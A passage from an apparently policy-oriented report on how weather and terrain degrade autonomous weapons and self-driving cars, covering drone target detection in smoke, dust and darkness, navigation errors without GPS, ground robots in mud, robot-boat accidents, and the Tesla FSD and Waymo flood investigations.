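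Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors of different designs on two sets of drone pictures, which show the ground from above, as an attack drone would see it. They added nine kinds of simulated weather and other disturbances to the pictures. They wrote the study at a high school and ran it on one consumer graphics card, but they released their code and all their results. The table gives results at the highest severity for the set taken from lower altitude, which contains 1,097 people in 862 pictures.

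| Condition | Share of people found |
|---|---|
| Clear | 88–89% |
| Rain | 78–86% |
| Sun glare on water | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 30–39% |
| Dust | 5–16% |
| Low light, equivalent to dusk | 0% |

Rain seems to have only a mild effect here, but in the pictures from higher altitude it left at most 6 percent of people detectable. The simulated rain streaks grew with the size of the picture, so they were much longer relative to the people in the higher-altitude pictures. The difference may therefore come from the simulation rather than the altitude.

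Smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, but one detector found 39 percent of people in smoke and only 6 percent in dust. Loss of contrast, the main effect of fog on cameras, therefore does not fully explain why detectors fail. The dust's colour or graininess may have made the pictures less like the training data, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test the two separately.

The risk depends on the kind of error as well as the number. In most conditions the detectors failed to find people, but glare also created false detections. For one detector, false detections rose from 33 to 655 while correct detections fell from about 960 to 690, so the share of detections that were correct dropped from 97 to 51 percent. A weapon that misses its target in smoke may cause no harm, but one that mistakes reflections for people may attack the reflections. Misses become dangerous when the weapon relies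 on the same software to spot bystanders and break off, because it cannot distinguish a street full of undetected people from an empty one.

### How false positives can outnumber real targets

A low false positive rate can still produce many mistaken attacks, because most objects in a search area are not targets. In a hypothetical example, drones examine 1,000 objects, 20 of which are targets, and attack everything their software identifies as a target. In good conditions, the software identifies 90 percent of the targets and mistakes 1 percent of the other objects for targets. In bad conditions, these rates are 60 and 5 percent.

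| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets attacked | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Other objects attacked | about 10 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Share of attacks on real targets | 65% | 20% |

In bad conditions the drones carry out more than twice as many attacks but hit fewer real targets. False positives account for most of the change. If bad weather lowered the detection rate to 60 percent but left the false positive rate at 1 percent, 55 percent of the attacks would still be on real targets.

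The general formula is

share of attacks on real targets = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the proportion of objects that are real targets, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The proportion p depends on where the weapon goes. Against a military column in which 200 of 1,000 objects are targets, 75 percent of attacks would be on real targets even in the bad conditions. On country roads with two targets among 1,000 objects, the figure would be 15 percent in good conditions and about 2 percent in bad ones. A weapon that performs well against an armoured column may therefore be very dangerous near a village, with no change in the software or the weather.

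Real false positive rates for autonomous weapons are not public. Maven's ten incorrect detections per square kilometre would mean 30 over a search area of three square kilometres, though Maven used different pictures and people chose the targets. The example also treats every mistake as independent, but drones running the same software would probably all misread the same snow-covered tractor.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives. To get back to 65 percent in the bad conditions while still detecting 60 percent of the targets, the software would need a false positive rate of about 0.7 percent, lower than in good weather. With a higher threshold, the software would probably also miss more targets. Developers can set the threshold properly only if they know how often the software errs in snow, which takes many tests in snow.

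### Retraining, simulated weather and checks for unfamiliar scenes

Retraining on pictures from the new conditions is the most direct remedy, and Maven's partial recovery in Ukraine suggests it works. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that a Maven algorithm did worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tests and updates the software in 90-day cycles. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that analysts check the software's identifications against a 2020 baseline in each cycle. In 2024 the corps's deputy commander still graded the system a "C".

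Ninety days is about as long as a season, but the first snowfall can change a landscape overnight. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 labelled pictures, according to The Economist. An army can prepare a winter version of the algorithm in advance if it has fought or trained in the same place before, but it may have few suitable pictures when a war starts somewhere new.

Real pictures of bad weather are also scarce. *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, 2023) described its data as the first real drone pictures for research on detecting vehicles in snow. The collection has 8,450 labelled frames with 26,313 cars, all from northern Sweden, according to *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (2024). For fog, *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) used a benchmark with 11,000 pairs of clear and artificially fogged drone pictures but only 600 pictures of real fog.

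Simulated weather is a cheaper source of training data. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second version of their detector on equal numbers of clear and artificially fogged pictures.

| Fog | Trained on clear pictures only | Trained on clear and foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Moderate | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Densest | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The gain in moderate fog is large, although the test fog came from the same simulation as the training fog. In clear air, the score fell by 9 percent, and false detections rose from about 3 to 5 percent of all detections. Training a weapon for fog may therefore cause somewhat more mistaken attacks on clear days. The paper cites an earlier study of detection by lidar and camera that found a similar pattern. There, mixed training recovered about 27 of the 43 points lost in fog but lowered the clear-weather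 score by 8 percent.

Improvement on simulated pictures does not always carry over to real ones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on two milder levels of simulated darkness. At a darker simulated level, the share of people the detectors found rose from zero to between 6 and 19 percent. On 300 real night pictures with 759 people, the best retrained detector found four, up from two before retraining. Those pictures showed lit city streets, unlike the training scenes, so darkness was not the only difficulty. In other conditions, one detector improved on average after retraining, while another got noticeably worse in 17 of 24.

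Developers can also correct the confidence scores without retraining the detector, by measuring how often detections with each score are right and adjusting the score to match. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a study in which this improved calibration in simulated fog, although the detector still located objects less accurately. It also warns that a threshold chosen in familiar conditions does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new ones. The correction normally needs labelled pictures from the new conditions, which developers don't have when, for example, snow first falls. Some methods avoid this need by retraining a detector on its own most confident detections, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that this reinforces errors if the confidence is misplaced.

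Developers could also add software that recognises unfamiliar input. It compares each picture, or the numbers in the network's later layers, with those from the training data, and blocks the attack if the difference is too great. This could help in cases where the confidence score fails, but there is little evidence for it on attack drones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest a simpler check, a light sensor that tells the operator when it is too dark for the detector, but they did not test one. Any such check needs its own threshold. A strict threshold may block every attack once it snows, while a loose one will let through a snow-covered tractor that happens to produce the same numbers as a tank.

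## Navigating and moving through wind, cold, mud and obstacles

A drone that recognises tanks perfectly is still dangerous if it looks for them in the wrong place. Weapons usually find their position with satellite navigation such as GPS. In Ukraine both sides jam those signals, which forces weapons to rely on their own sensors and stored maps. Weather and terrain cause errors in this navigation and can also physically stop the weapon.

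When a drone's battery dies over a forest or a robot sinks into mud, the army loses a weapon and perhaps a fight, but bystanders are seldom hurt. A drone that drifts several kilometres off course without detecting the error is more dangerous to them, because it arrives armed in the wrong place and, if it is autonomous, will begin to search for targets there.

### Dead reckoning

Dead reckoning relies on speed, heading and time. Its weakness is that a drone measures its speed through the air, and the air moves too. If the drone cannot measure a crosswind of 5 metres per second, a gentle breeze, its error after ten minutes is

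5 m/s × 600 s = 3,000 m

At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone has flown about 17 kilometres by then and is 3 kilometres to one side of the position its software has calculated.

Accelerometers can detect the push of the wind, but their readings contain errors. The software adds up accelerations to get speed and adds up speeds to get position, so a constant sensor error b grows into a position error of ½·b·t² after time t. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, becomes 1.8 kilometres in ten minutes. Cruise missiles carry much more accurate instruments, but these are too expensive for a cheap attack drone.

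A downward-looking camera accounts for the wind by measuring how fast the ground passes below, a method called visual odometry. Its errors build up more slowly, as Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025), in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, measured at a German competition for drones flying below 25 metres without satellite signals. On flights of about 0.9 to 1.4 kilometres, the winning team's typical error with odometry alone was between 8 and 53 metres. Only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres, and the most common difficulty was getting reliable odometry at all.

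Odometry needs visible texture on the ground. In simulator tests, one widely used program lost track over areas without texture, and fresh snow would probably cause the same problem. Odometry also needs a correct heading. At the competition, the compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in places, and the team found compasses unreliable near buildings and reinforced concrete. A drone that flew one kilometre with a 30-degree heading error would end up about 500 metres from its intended position.

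### Terrain matching with heights

Dead reckoning only gets worse with time, so a weapon on a long flight needs an occasional fresh fix. Cruise missiles have long obtained one by comparing the ground below with a stored height map. A radar altimeter measures the distance to the ground, and the missile subtracts this from its own altitude to get the height of the terrain. After several measurements it has a profile. The software slides the profile along the map and, at each position k, adds up the differences between the measured heights h and the mapped heights m:

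S(k) = |h₁ − m(k+1)| + |h₂ − m(k+2)| + |h₃ − m(k+3)| + …

The position with the smallest sum is the best match. The table shows how this works with three measurements, in metres.

| Ground | Measured | Place on the map | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | 12, 30, 21 | 10, 31, 20 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Hills | 12, 30, 21 | 25, 15, 28 | 13 + 15 + 7 = 35 |
| Flat | 20, 21, 20 | 20, 20, 21 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
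| Flat | 20, 21, 20 | 21, 20, 20 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |

One place fits clearly best in the hills, but on flat ground the two places fit equally well, so the software has no basis for choosing between them. Both also have a lower sum than the correct place in the hills, so a low sum doesn't prove that a match is reliable. The software has to check how much better the best match is than the next best. Real profiles have many more points, but extra points add little information over a lake or a level plain.

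Weather can make the method fail even in the hills. Many aircraft calculate their altitude from air pressure. A passing front can easily change the pressure by 1.2 hectopascals, which near sea level shifts the altitude reading by about 10 metres. If every height in the hill example comes out 10 metres too high, the profile becomes 22, 40, 31. The sum is then 32 for the correct place and 31 for the wrong place, so the method picks the wrong place. Matching the steps between neighbouring heights avoids this, because a constant error cancels out. The measured steps are +18 and −9, which differ from those at the correct place by a total of 5 and from those at the wrong place by a total of 50.

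Werner and colleagues used a related method in which a drone built a small height map with lidar, kept only edges more than 5 metres high, and looked for the same pattern of trees and buildings in public survey data. In one forest flight this cut the typical error from 53 to 7 metres. On two flights where odometry was already good, the correction made the position estimate one or two metres worse. Over open fields the drone had little to match, so it relied mostly on odometry. The software often found several separate groups of possible positions, partly because different places looked alike, and it used the largest group.

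Water also causes problems for lidar, because a smooth surface returns little of the laser light. *Terrain Perception for Agricultural UAVs in Complex Farmland via Rotating mmWave Radar* (2026) found that when a farm drone flew over water, its radar could provide a usable height profile but lidar could not. Even radar would be of limited use for terrain matching there, because one stretch of water has the same height as the next.

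### Matching camera pictures with stored images

Small drones more often navigate by matching pictures of the ground than by matching its height. Euromaidan Press's *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes drones that strike up to 200 kilometres behind the front, citing Ukraine's defence ministry. An operator flies the drone to a target area, where onboard software takes over and compares roads, rivers and the contours of the landscape with satellite images stored before the flight. Such software generally picks out distinctive points like road junctions, searches for the same pattern in the stored image, and calculates where the camera would have to be to see the points in that arrangement.

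The stored image shows the ground as it was on the day the satellite passed. Snow hides the edges of roads and fields. A flood moves the riverbank and puts water where the image has farmland. Open water has no fixed points, only waves. Leaves and crops change colour over the year, and a harvest can remove the pattern of a field in an afternoon. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) lists seasonal change among the main difficulties and uses a method that matches the arrangement of buildings, which depends less on the season.

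In a shelled town, however, some of those buildings are gone. *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) points out that in fast-changing cities and disaster areas, buildings and ground may change after a survey, so that the height data no longer match the image map. Shelling causes the same mismatch along a front line, and it also burns down tree lines that would have been good landmarks. New satellite images help only if someone obtains and loads them before launch.

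Low flight makes picture matching even harder, because a drone near the ground films walls and the sides of trees, while satellite images show roofs and treetops. Some teams at the German competition tried to match their camera pictures to satellite images while flying below 25 metres, which Werner and colleagues report was highly unreliable. When cloud is low, a drone above it cannot see the ground, and a drone below it may be so low that its camera view does not resemble the stored image.

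### From a wrong position to a wrong target

Navigation software usually combines the methods. Dead reckoning gives a rough position, and the software searches for a match nearby. The larger the possible error, the wider it has to search. If the position is uncertain by 300 metres, the search circle covers about 0.3 square kilometres. At 3 kilometres it covers about 28 square kilometres, a hundred times as much, and contains more places that look alike. An unmeasured wind increases the possible error, so it also raises the chance of a false match. A false match can be worse than none, because the software may then treat the wrong position as certain.

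Limits on where a weapon may attack do not catch this error. Suppose users restrict a drone to a square with sides of 1.7 kilometres, about 3 square kilometres. If its calculated position is off by 3 kilometres, the area it actually searches does not overlap with the permitted one. Every boundary check still succeeds, because the software has only the calculated position to check. Near a border, the same error could put the drone in another country.

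A drone could guard against this by estimating how far off its position might be and aborting once the possible error exceeds, say, a quarter of the width of its search area. This would keep some armed drones from reaching the wrong place, but it would also end many missions on windy days and over snow. It would not help if the drone had confidently matched the terrain to the wrong location. The Ukrainian ministry's account includes no such rule, though the ministry may have left out the details on purpose. The danger is smaller with last-mile autonomy, because a pilot looks at the surroundings before choosing the target and may notice that it is the wrong village.

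### Wind, ice and cold batteries

Wind also affects whether a drone reaches its target. A drone with an airspeed of 100 kilometres an hour travels over the ground at only 60 in a headwind of 40, so a ten-kilometre flight takes ten minutes instead of six. Wind is usually weaker close to the ground. In the Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense*, a Ukrainian interceptor pilot, Vladyslav, described how to use this. To reach a target ten kilometres away in such a wind, Vladyslav would fly the first eight kilometres low and at minimum speed, then climb gradually. Flying low increases the risk of hitting trees and wires.

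Besides covering the camera, ice adds weight and changes the shape of propeller blades and wings, so they produce less lift. RBC-Ukraine reports that ice on antennas can also weaken the radio link. Uneven ice makes propellers vibrate, which may affect navigation. Werner and colleagues saw position errors rise sharply when the mounts that shielded their sensors from vibration failed, although ice was not the cause.

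Cold raises a battery's internal resistance and reduces the energy it can deliver. An instructor told RBC-Ukraine that a drone that flies for about an hour in summer may fly for about 40 minutes in winter on the same batteries. The instructor meant this as an illustration, not a measurement, but the article also gives a loss of about a third as the general rule. The effects of cold and wind multiply. A one-way drone that could cover 100 kilometres in still summer air would cover 67 with a third less flight time, and only 40 if it also flew into a 40 km/h headwind.

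Official temperature limits for drones are rarely lower than −10°C, but RBC-Ukraine reports that experienced crews have flown at −28°C. Vladyslav keeps drones warm until launch and uses little throttle until the battery has warmed itself up. Manufacturers can add insulation and heating, but the extra weight reduces the drone's range or the size of warhead it can carry. An autonomous drone needs the pilots' precautions written into its software. If the software plans flights using the battery's summer capacity, the drone will set off for targets it cannot reach in the cold and come down on the way with its warhead on board.

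### The interceptors of the winter of 2025–26

Ukraine had counted on cheap interceptor drones to shoot down Russian long-range attack drones and save scarce missiles. In the winter of 2025–26, temperatures fell to −20°C for the first time since the full-scale invasion, and there was also fog, low cloud and frequent snow or rain. The aviation expert and air force reservist Anatolii Khrapchynsky told the Kyiv Independent that interceptors had been effective in good weather, but not at −20°C or in snow or rain. On 12 February 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, wrote that surface-to-air missiles remained the main and most effective defence in difficult weather, and listed interceptor drones among the defences for favourable weather.

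The weather hampered the attackers less. Russia's Shahed-type drones have piston or jet engines, which produce heat. They also spend more of the flight above the clouds and depend less on a pilot's view. The weather grounded many other Russian models, but Russia could use missiles instead.

"Grounded" overstates the evidence. Pilots continued to fly, and the General Staff declined to say how effective interceptors were, so there is no count of missed interceptions or of the share caused by weather. At the same time, Vladyslav's unit received too few drones, and Russian reconnaissance drones had become better at dodging. The interceptors were also mostly piloted, and the ones Vladyslav's unit received had no last-mile autonomy. Their trouble is therefore evidence about batteries, airframes and cameras, but not about recognition software.

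It is still a clear example of common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once for the same reason. Buying twice as many interceptors adds little protection on a night when the cold weakens all of them. People can also be harmed when a defensive weapon fails to arrive. Russian attacks that winter left millions of people without light and heating, though nobody can say how many of the drones in those attacks would have been stopped by interceptors in better weather.

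### Trees, wires and buildings

A drone can avoid an obstacle only if its map or sensors show it in time, and maps leave things out. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) describes how a terrain model can miss raised ground between its data points, so that a small drone flies closer to the ground than planned. The model may also smooth over a gully, so that the ground is farther away than the software expects. This can put the ground outside the range of distances at which the drone's recognition software works.

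Wires are the hardest obstacles for a camera to detect. In a 640-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree view, a cable 2 centimetres thick fills less than one pixel until it is about 6 metres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than a quarter of a second. The camera may detect a dark cable earlier against a bright sky, but may miss it entirely against a forest in dull light.

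Attack drones fly faster than the research drones that avoid obstacles well. Werner and colleagues' drone mapped a square of up to 60 by 60 metres around itself, and the size of this map limited how fast it could safely fly. Its flights averaged less than 2 metres per second, roughly walking pace. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour with the same 30-metre view ahead would have about one second to detect a tree, plan a way around it and turn. A cheap attack drone without lidar has less information about the obstacles ahead. Most collisions stop the drone before it reaches its target, but the warhead comes down with it, and wires and buildings tend to be where people live.

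### Ground robots in mud and broken country

By autumn 2026, Ukraine had contracted more than 20,000 ground robots that year, according to UNIAN, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. They haul supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes carry guns or explosives. People drive most of them remotely. Ukrainian units' reports about mud and snow should apply to autonomous robots too, since wheels sink whether a person or software is steering. The reports are weaker evidence of how well software would choose a route.

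Mud stops a vehicle when the soil gives way under its wheels or tracks faster than they can push against it. In Euromaidan Press's *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil*, a robot unit commander called Nazar says that the heavy soil clogs moving parts after rain, and that many models pass their trials and then fail on their first combat mission. Trying to rescue a stuck robot can lead to a greater loss than the original mishap. In Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025), a commander recounts how the Russians destroyed a robot that its unit had sent with a winch to free another from mud, and how the stuck robot later got away.

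Frost can help robots cross wet ground because freezing water binds the soil together. A field that was impassable in October may carry a loaded robot in January. RBC-Ukraine's sources expect this benefit mainly in eastern Ukraine, where cold spells last longer. Near the southern coast, the temperature often swings around zero, so a firm route can turn to mud in the next thaw. Deep snow, ice crust and obstacles hidden under the snow hinder even tracked robots. A separate RBC-Ukraine article notes that the running gear of a robot waiting in ambush in wet mud may also freeze solid.

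The effect of weather and terrain is difficult to quantify. In July and August, ground robots carried about 80 percent of the frontline supplies of one unit in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, but the share fell to 50 percent as the weather worsened, according to Odessa Journal's *Up to 80% of cargo deliveries are carried out by ground drones*. The company commander blamed both ground conditions and a shortage of robots. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* quotes an officer who says that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough terrain. Drones probably cause more of these failures than terrain does. Recorded missions rose from 7,511 in January to 19,940 in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*, but the fleet also grew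 over those months, so the rise cannot be attributed to summer conditions.

Robots seem to do better in prepared trials. Defence Blog's *Ukraine runs largest ground drone trial yet* reports that Ukraine's defence technology agency Brave1 sent more than 70 robots over an unfamiliar ten-kilometre course under jamming, and most of them finished. However, finishing a course once is much easier than surviving weeks of wet soil.

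Broken ground also hides obstacles from a robot's cameras and interrupts its radio link. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, former US bomb disposal technician Jorge Rivero recalls spending nearly 40 minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013 because none of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit. His team's missions failed most often because the robot lost its signal behind ditches and buildings. Russia's Uran-9, a remotely controlled robot tank with a 30 mm cannon, also lost its signal in Syria. A Russian military researcher reported in 2018 that its control range among low buildings had shrunk to a few hundred metres, that operators had lost contact 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, and that parts of the suspension had broken. After Russian robots in Ukraine lost access to Starlink satellite internet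 in February 2026, they regularly lost their signal in low-lying ground, The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports.

Such losses are a strong reason to let the robot drive itself, but the places where the link fails, such as ditches, ravines and ruins, are also among the hardest for driving software to navigate.

### How well software drives off-road

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 starters finished. The best vehicle travelled 7.4 miles before it got stuck on an embankment. A year later five vehicles completed a similar course, though they followed a detailed list of waypoints along existing tracks.

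Autonomous vehicles have improved greatly since then. According to DARPA (2024), vehicles in its RACER programme drove themselves more than 150 miles in late 2023 across Texan terrain that the teams had never seen, with bushes, slopes, ditches and creek crossings. They performed equally well at night. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that soldiers used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise in late 2025, without relying on GPS or mapped routes, and that retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. DARPA does not say in either account how often the vehicles got stuck or needed help.

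University trials have measured how much of a route smaller robots can drive by themselves. This depends a lot on whether the software can tell soft obstacles from hard ones. Tall grass and a low wall have much the same shape in lidar data. In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot five times along a 1,277-metre route. In one mode, the robot judged the terrain by shape alone. In the other, it could also send lidar pictures of a blocked path to the AI model GPT-5, which estimated how hard the crossing would be. The table gives the share of each stretch that the robot drove by itself.

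| Stretch | Shape only | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 100% | 100% |
| Buildings | 85% | 96% |
| Woods | 23% | 93% |
| Grass | 12% | 100% |

With GPT-5, the robot still needed human help at a closed fence, a fallen branch and a mannequin, and it was right to stop at each. The complete route took 65 minutes instead of 45. A combat robot may not be able to use GPT-5, because the model ran on remote computers, which a robot behind a ditch or under jamming cannot reach. A smaller model on board might work, but the trial did not include one.

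Stopping at grass is a safe error, but software can also underestimate hazards, especially things it has never hit. In simulations reported in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025), one program drove at a tree and a fallen log as if it could pass through them, because its training data contained no such collisions. It also failed to detect rocks under leaves.

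Cameras and lidar cannot measure traction directly. A vehicle begins to slide when the tangent of the slope exceeds the coefficient of friction. If rain lowers that coefficient from 0.6 to 0.2, the steepest slope the vehicle can hold falls from 31 to 11 degrees, but a lidar records the same slope in both cases. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the robot's wheels slipped even on dry gravel, and it could not recover in 20 of 67 runs. In another 14, it hit roots, thin trunks and other narrow objects too small for its height map. Slip also causes errors in dead reckoning. If a robot counts 100 metres of wheel rotation but has moved only 70, it is 30 metres short of its calculated position.

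Ditches are easy to miss because they lie below the line of sight. From a sensor at height h, at a distance d from a ditch of width w, the visible part of the far wall is only h·w/d deep. For a sensor one metre up and a ditch one metre wide, that is 5 centimetres from 20 metres away and 20 centimetres from 5 metres away. When planning software detects a ditch, it usually treats it as impassable and takes a long detour. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) describes a vehicle that takes its own speed into account and crossed a snow-filled ditch in 40 percent of the time the comparison system needed. This approach works only if the software has judged the ditch correctly, and snow hides how deep it is. Flood water hides the depth of a road in the same way, and has trapped robotaxis.

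Most of these errors leave a robot stranded. Unlike a stranded supply robot, an armed one may remain dangerous. The Lowy Institute describes footage of a robot that carried 12 anti-tank mines to a building where Russian soldiers were sheltering. If a robot like that got stuck on a village road, the explosives would still be there when the villagers came back. A stranded robot with a gun and autonomous targeting would be worse, because it could keep selecting targets from a position nobody had chosen.

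### Robot boats

A small robot boat carries its sensors only a metre or two above the water, so waves of that height can hide another low boat from them. Wave crests also return radar echoes. As the hull pitches and slams, it keeps swinging the cameras away from the horizon, and spray on the lens obscures their view.

The known facts about two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 do not show that robot boats cannot cope with the sea, although the accidents are sometimes cited as evidence of this. On 23 June, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain went into the water but was unhurt. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that a person had started the engine with an accidental command. In July, off California, a boat made by Saronic stalled,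 and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat ran into its side and over its deck.

In the video of the July collision, the moving boat hits a wave and rises out of the water just before the impact. Nobody has shown that the wave caused the collision. The stalled boat was in the way regardless of the wave, and it is not publicly known why the other boat did not steer around it. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried in Dawn, cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The only specific cause on record for either accident is the inadvertent command in June.

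Weather matters more for what happens after such a fault. Unlike a drone, which falls within seconds of losing power, a stalled boat stays afloat and drifts. A current of half a metre per second carries it 43 kilometres in a day, perhaps into a shipping lane or onto a beach. If it has explosives on board, it can still be armed when it gets there.

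## Self-driving cars and the limits of their operating conditions

Self-driving cars meet the same fog, glare and floods as military robots, but they crash on public roads, where regulators can demand records and passengers film what happens. Limits on operating conditions, degradation detection and fallback are meant to protect them from bad weather. Accidents in the United States since 2023 show how each safeguard can fail.

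### Three safeguards

A system's operating conditions are the weather, places, times and speeds that its engineers designed it for and its operator has approved. Engineers of self-driving cars call them the operational design domain. A robotaxi company may approve its cars for city streets in rain but not in snow, and keep them in the depot when snow is forecast. An army could likewise set a maximum wind speed and a minimum visibility for launching a search drone. Such limits fail if they are too loose, or if the weather worsens after the vehicle has set off.

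Degradation detection is a system's ability to detect when its own sensor data is no longer good enough. It has to work while the vehicle is moving, often using the same camera images that have deteriorated. Simple measures can be misleading. In the German test hall, for example, overall contrast was highest in fog. More complex detectors are trained on examples of fog and glare. Like target recognition software, they can miss what they are meant to detect or raise false alarms.

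Fallback is what a system does when it can no longer operate safely, such as stopping, aborting or handing over to a person. With driver assistance, the driver has to take over. A driverless car has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by stopping. The software may pick the wrong action, and even the right one can create a new danger because a stopped car is an obstacle to other traffic.

Strict limits on a vehicle's operating conditions can make up for a weak fallback, because the vehicle will rarely need it. But even a good fallback doesn't help when the vehicle fails to detect that it has left those conditions, because the fallback will not start.

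### Tesla and the failure to notice

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added a degradation detection system through a software update.

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into four crashes that happened after Teslas using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, found that FSD had either not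 detected common conditions that impaired its cameras or not warned the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning at the last moment is of little use to a driver. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the driver needs at least

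t = r + v/(2a)

seconds of warning, where r is the reaction time, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. At 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 m/s), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, t is about 3.5 seconds, during which a car at constant speed covers 97 metres. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², t rises to 5 seconds, or 138 metres. In fog that hides everything beyond 80 metres, a driver at this speed cannot stop in time even if the warning comes the moment the obstacle appears. The system therefore has to warn about the fog itself, before there is anything to hit.

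Several delays can use up this time. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and disengage. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data contained, and how often the detector missed bad visibility or reported it falsely.

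The balance between false and missed detections may explain part of the problem, though no public evidence shows that it does. Drivers dislike needless alarms and sudden braking, so a developer has a reason to make the detector less sensitive. NHTSA asked which changes Tesla had made to reduce false detections and how those changes had affected missed detections. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

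The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, and the next day began developing an update to the degradation detection system. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It would apparently not have changed the other six. In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026 the regulator did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

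Limits on operating conditions could have kept FSD out of thick fog, but Tesla's public statements encourage drivers to use it there. The July letter lists a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claiming that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and one by the company that it can drive in "whiteout conditions". NHTSA asked whether such statements match what the system can do. The circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they had to act. If so, FSD's failure to detect poor visibility also kept its fallback, the driver, from taking over. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) relates the account of a driver who swerved at the last moment after a car on FSD did not slow down for a moving train at a crossing in fog.

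On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's opening document covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. It also extends the concern to the updated version of the detection system. Tesla's answers to the 24 requests in the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and false detections. A timeline in the October Digital Trends article lists no step in this investigation after March.

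Outsiders can check little of this. In the spring, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. One document that Tesla handed over is titled "Radar Saves Us". The regulator considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone, but only the title is public.

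### Waymo and the failure to act

On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi with no passengers was travelling through San Antonio, Texas, on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt.

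The car's sensors were working and detected the danger ahead, but the car responded in a way that would have been appropriate for shallow water. The filing describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on higher-speed roads, and does not give a cause.

A simple calculation shows how software could make this error. Suppose that p is the probability that the water is too deep, F the cost of driving into deep water and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice whenever p·F is greater than (1 − p)·S, which is the same as

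p > S/(S + F)

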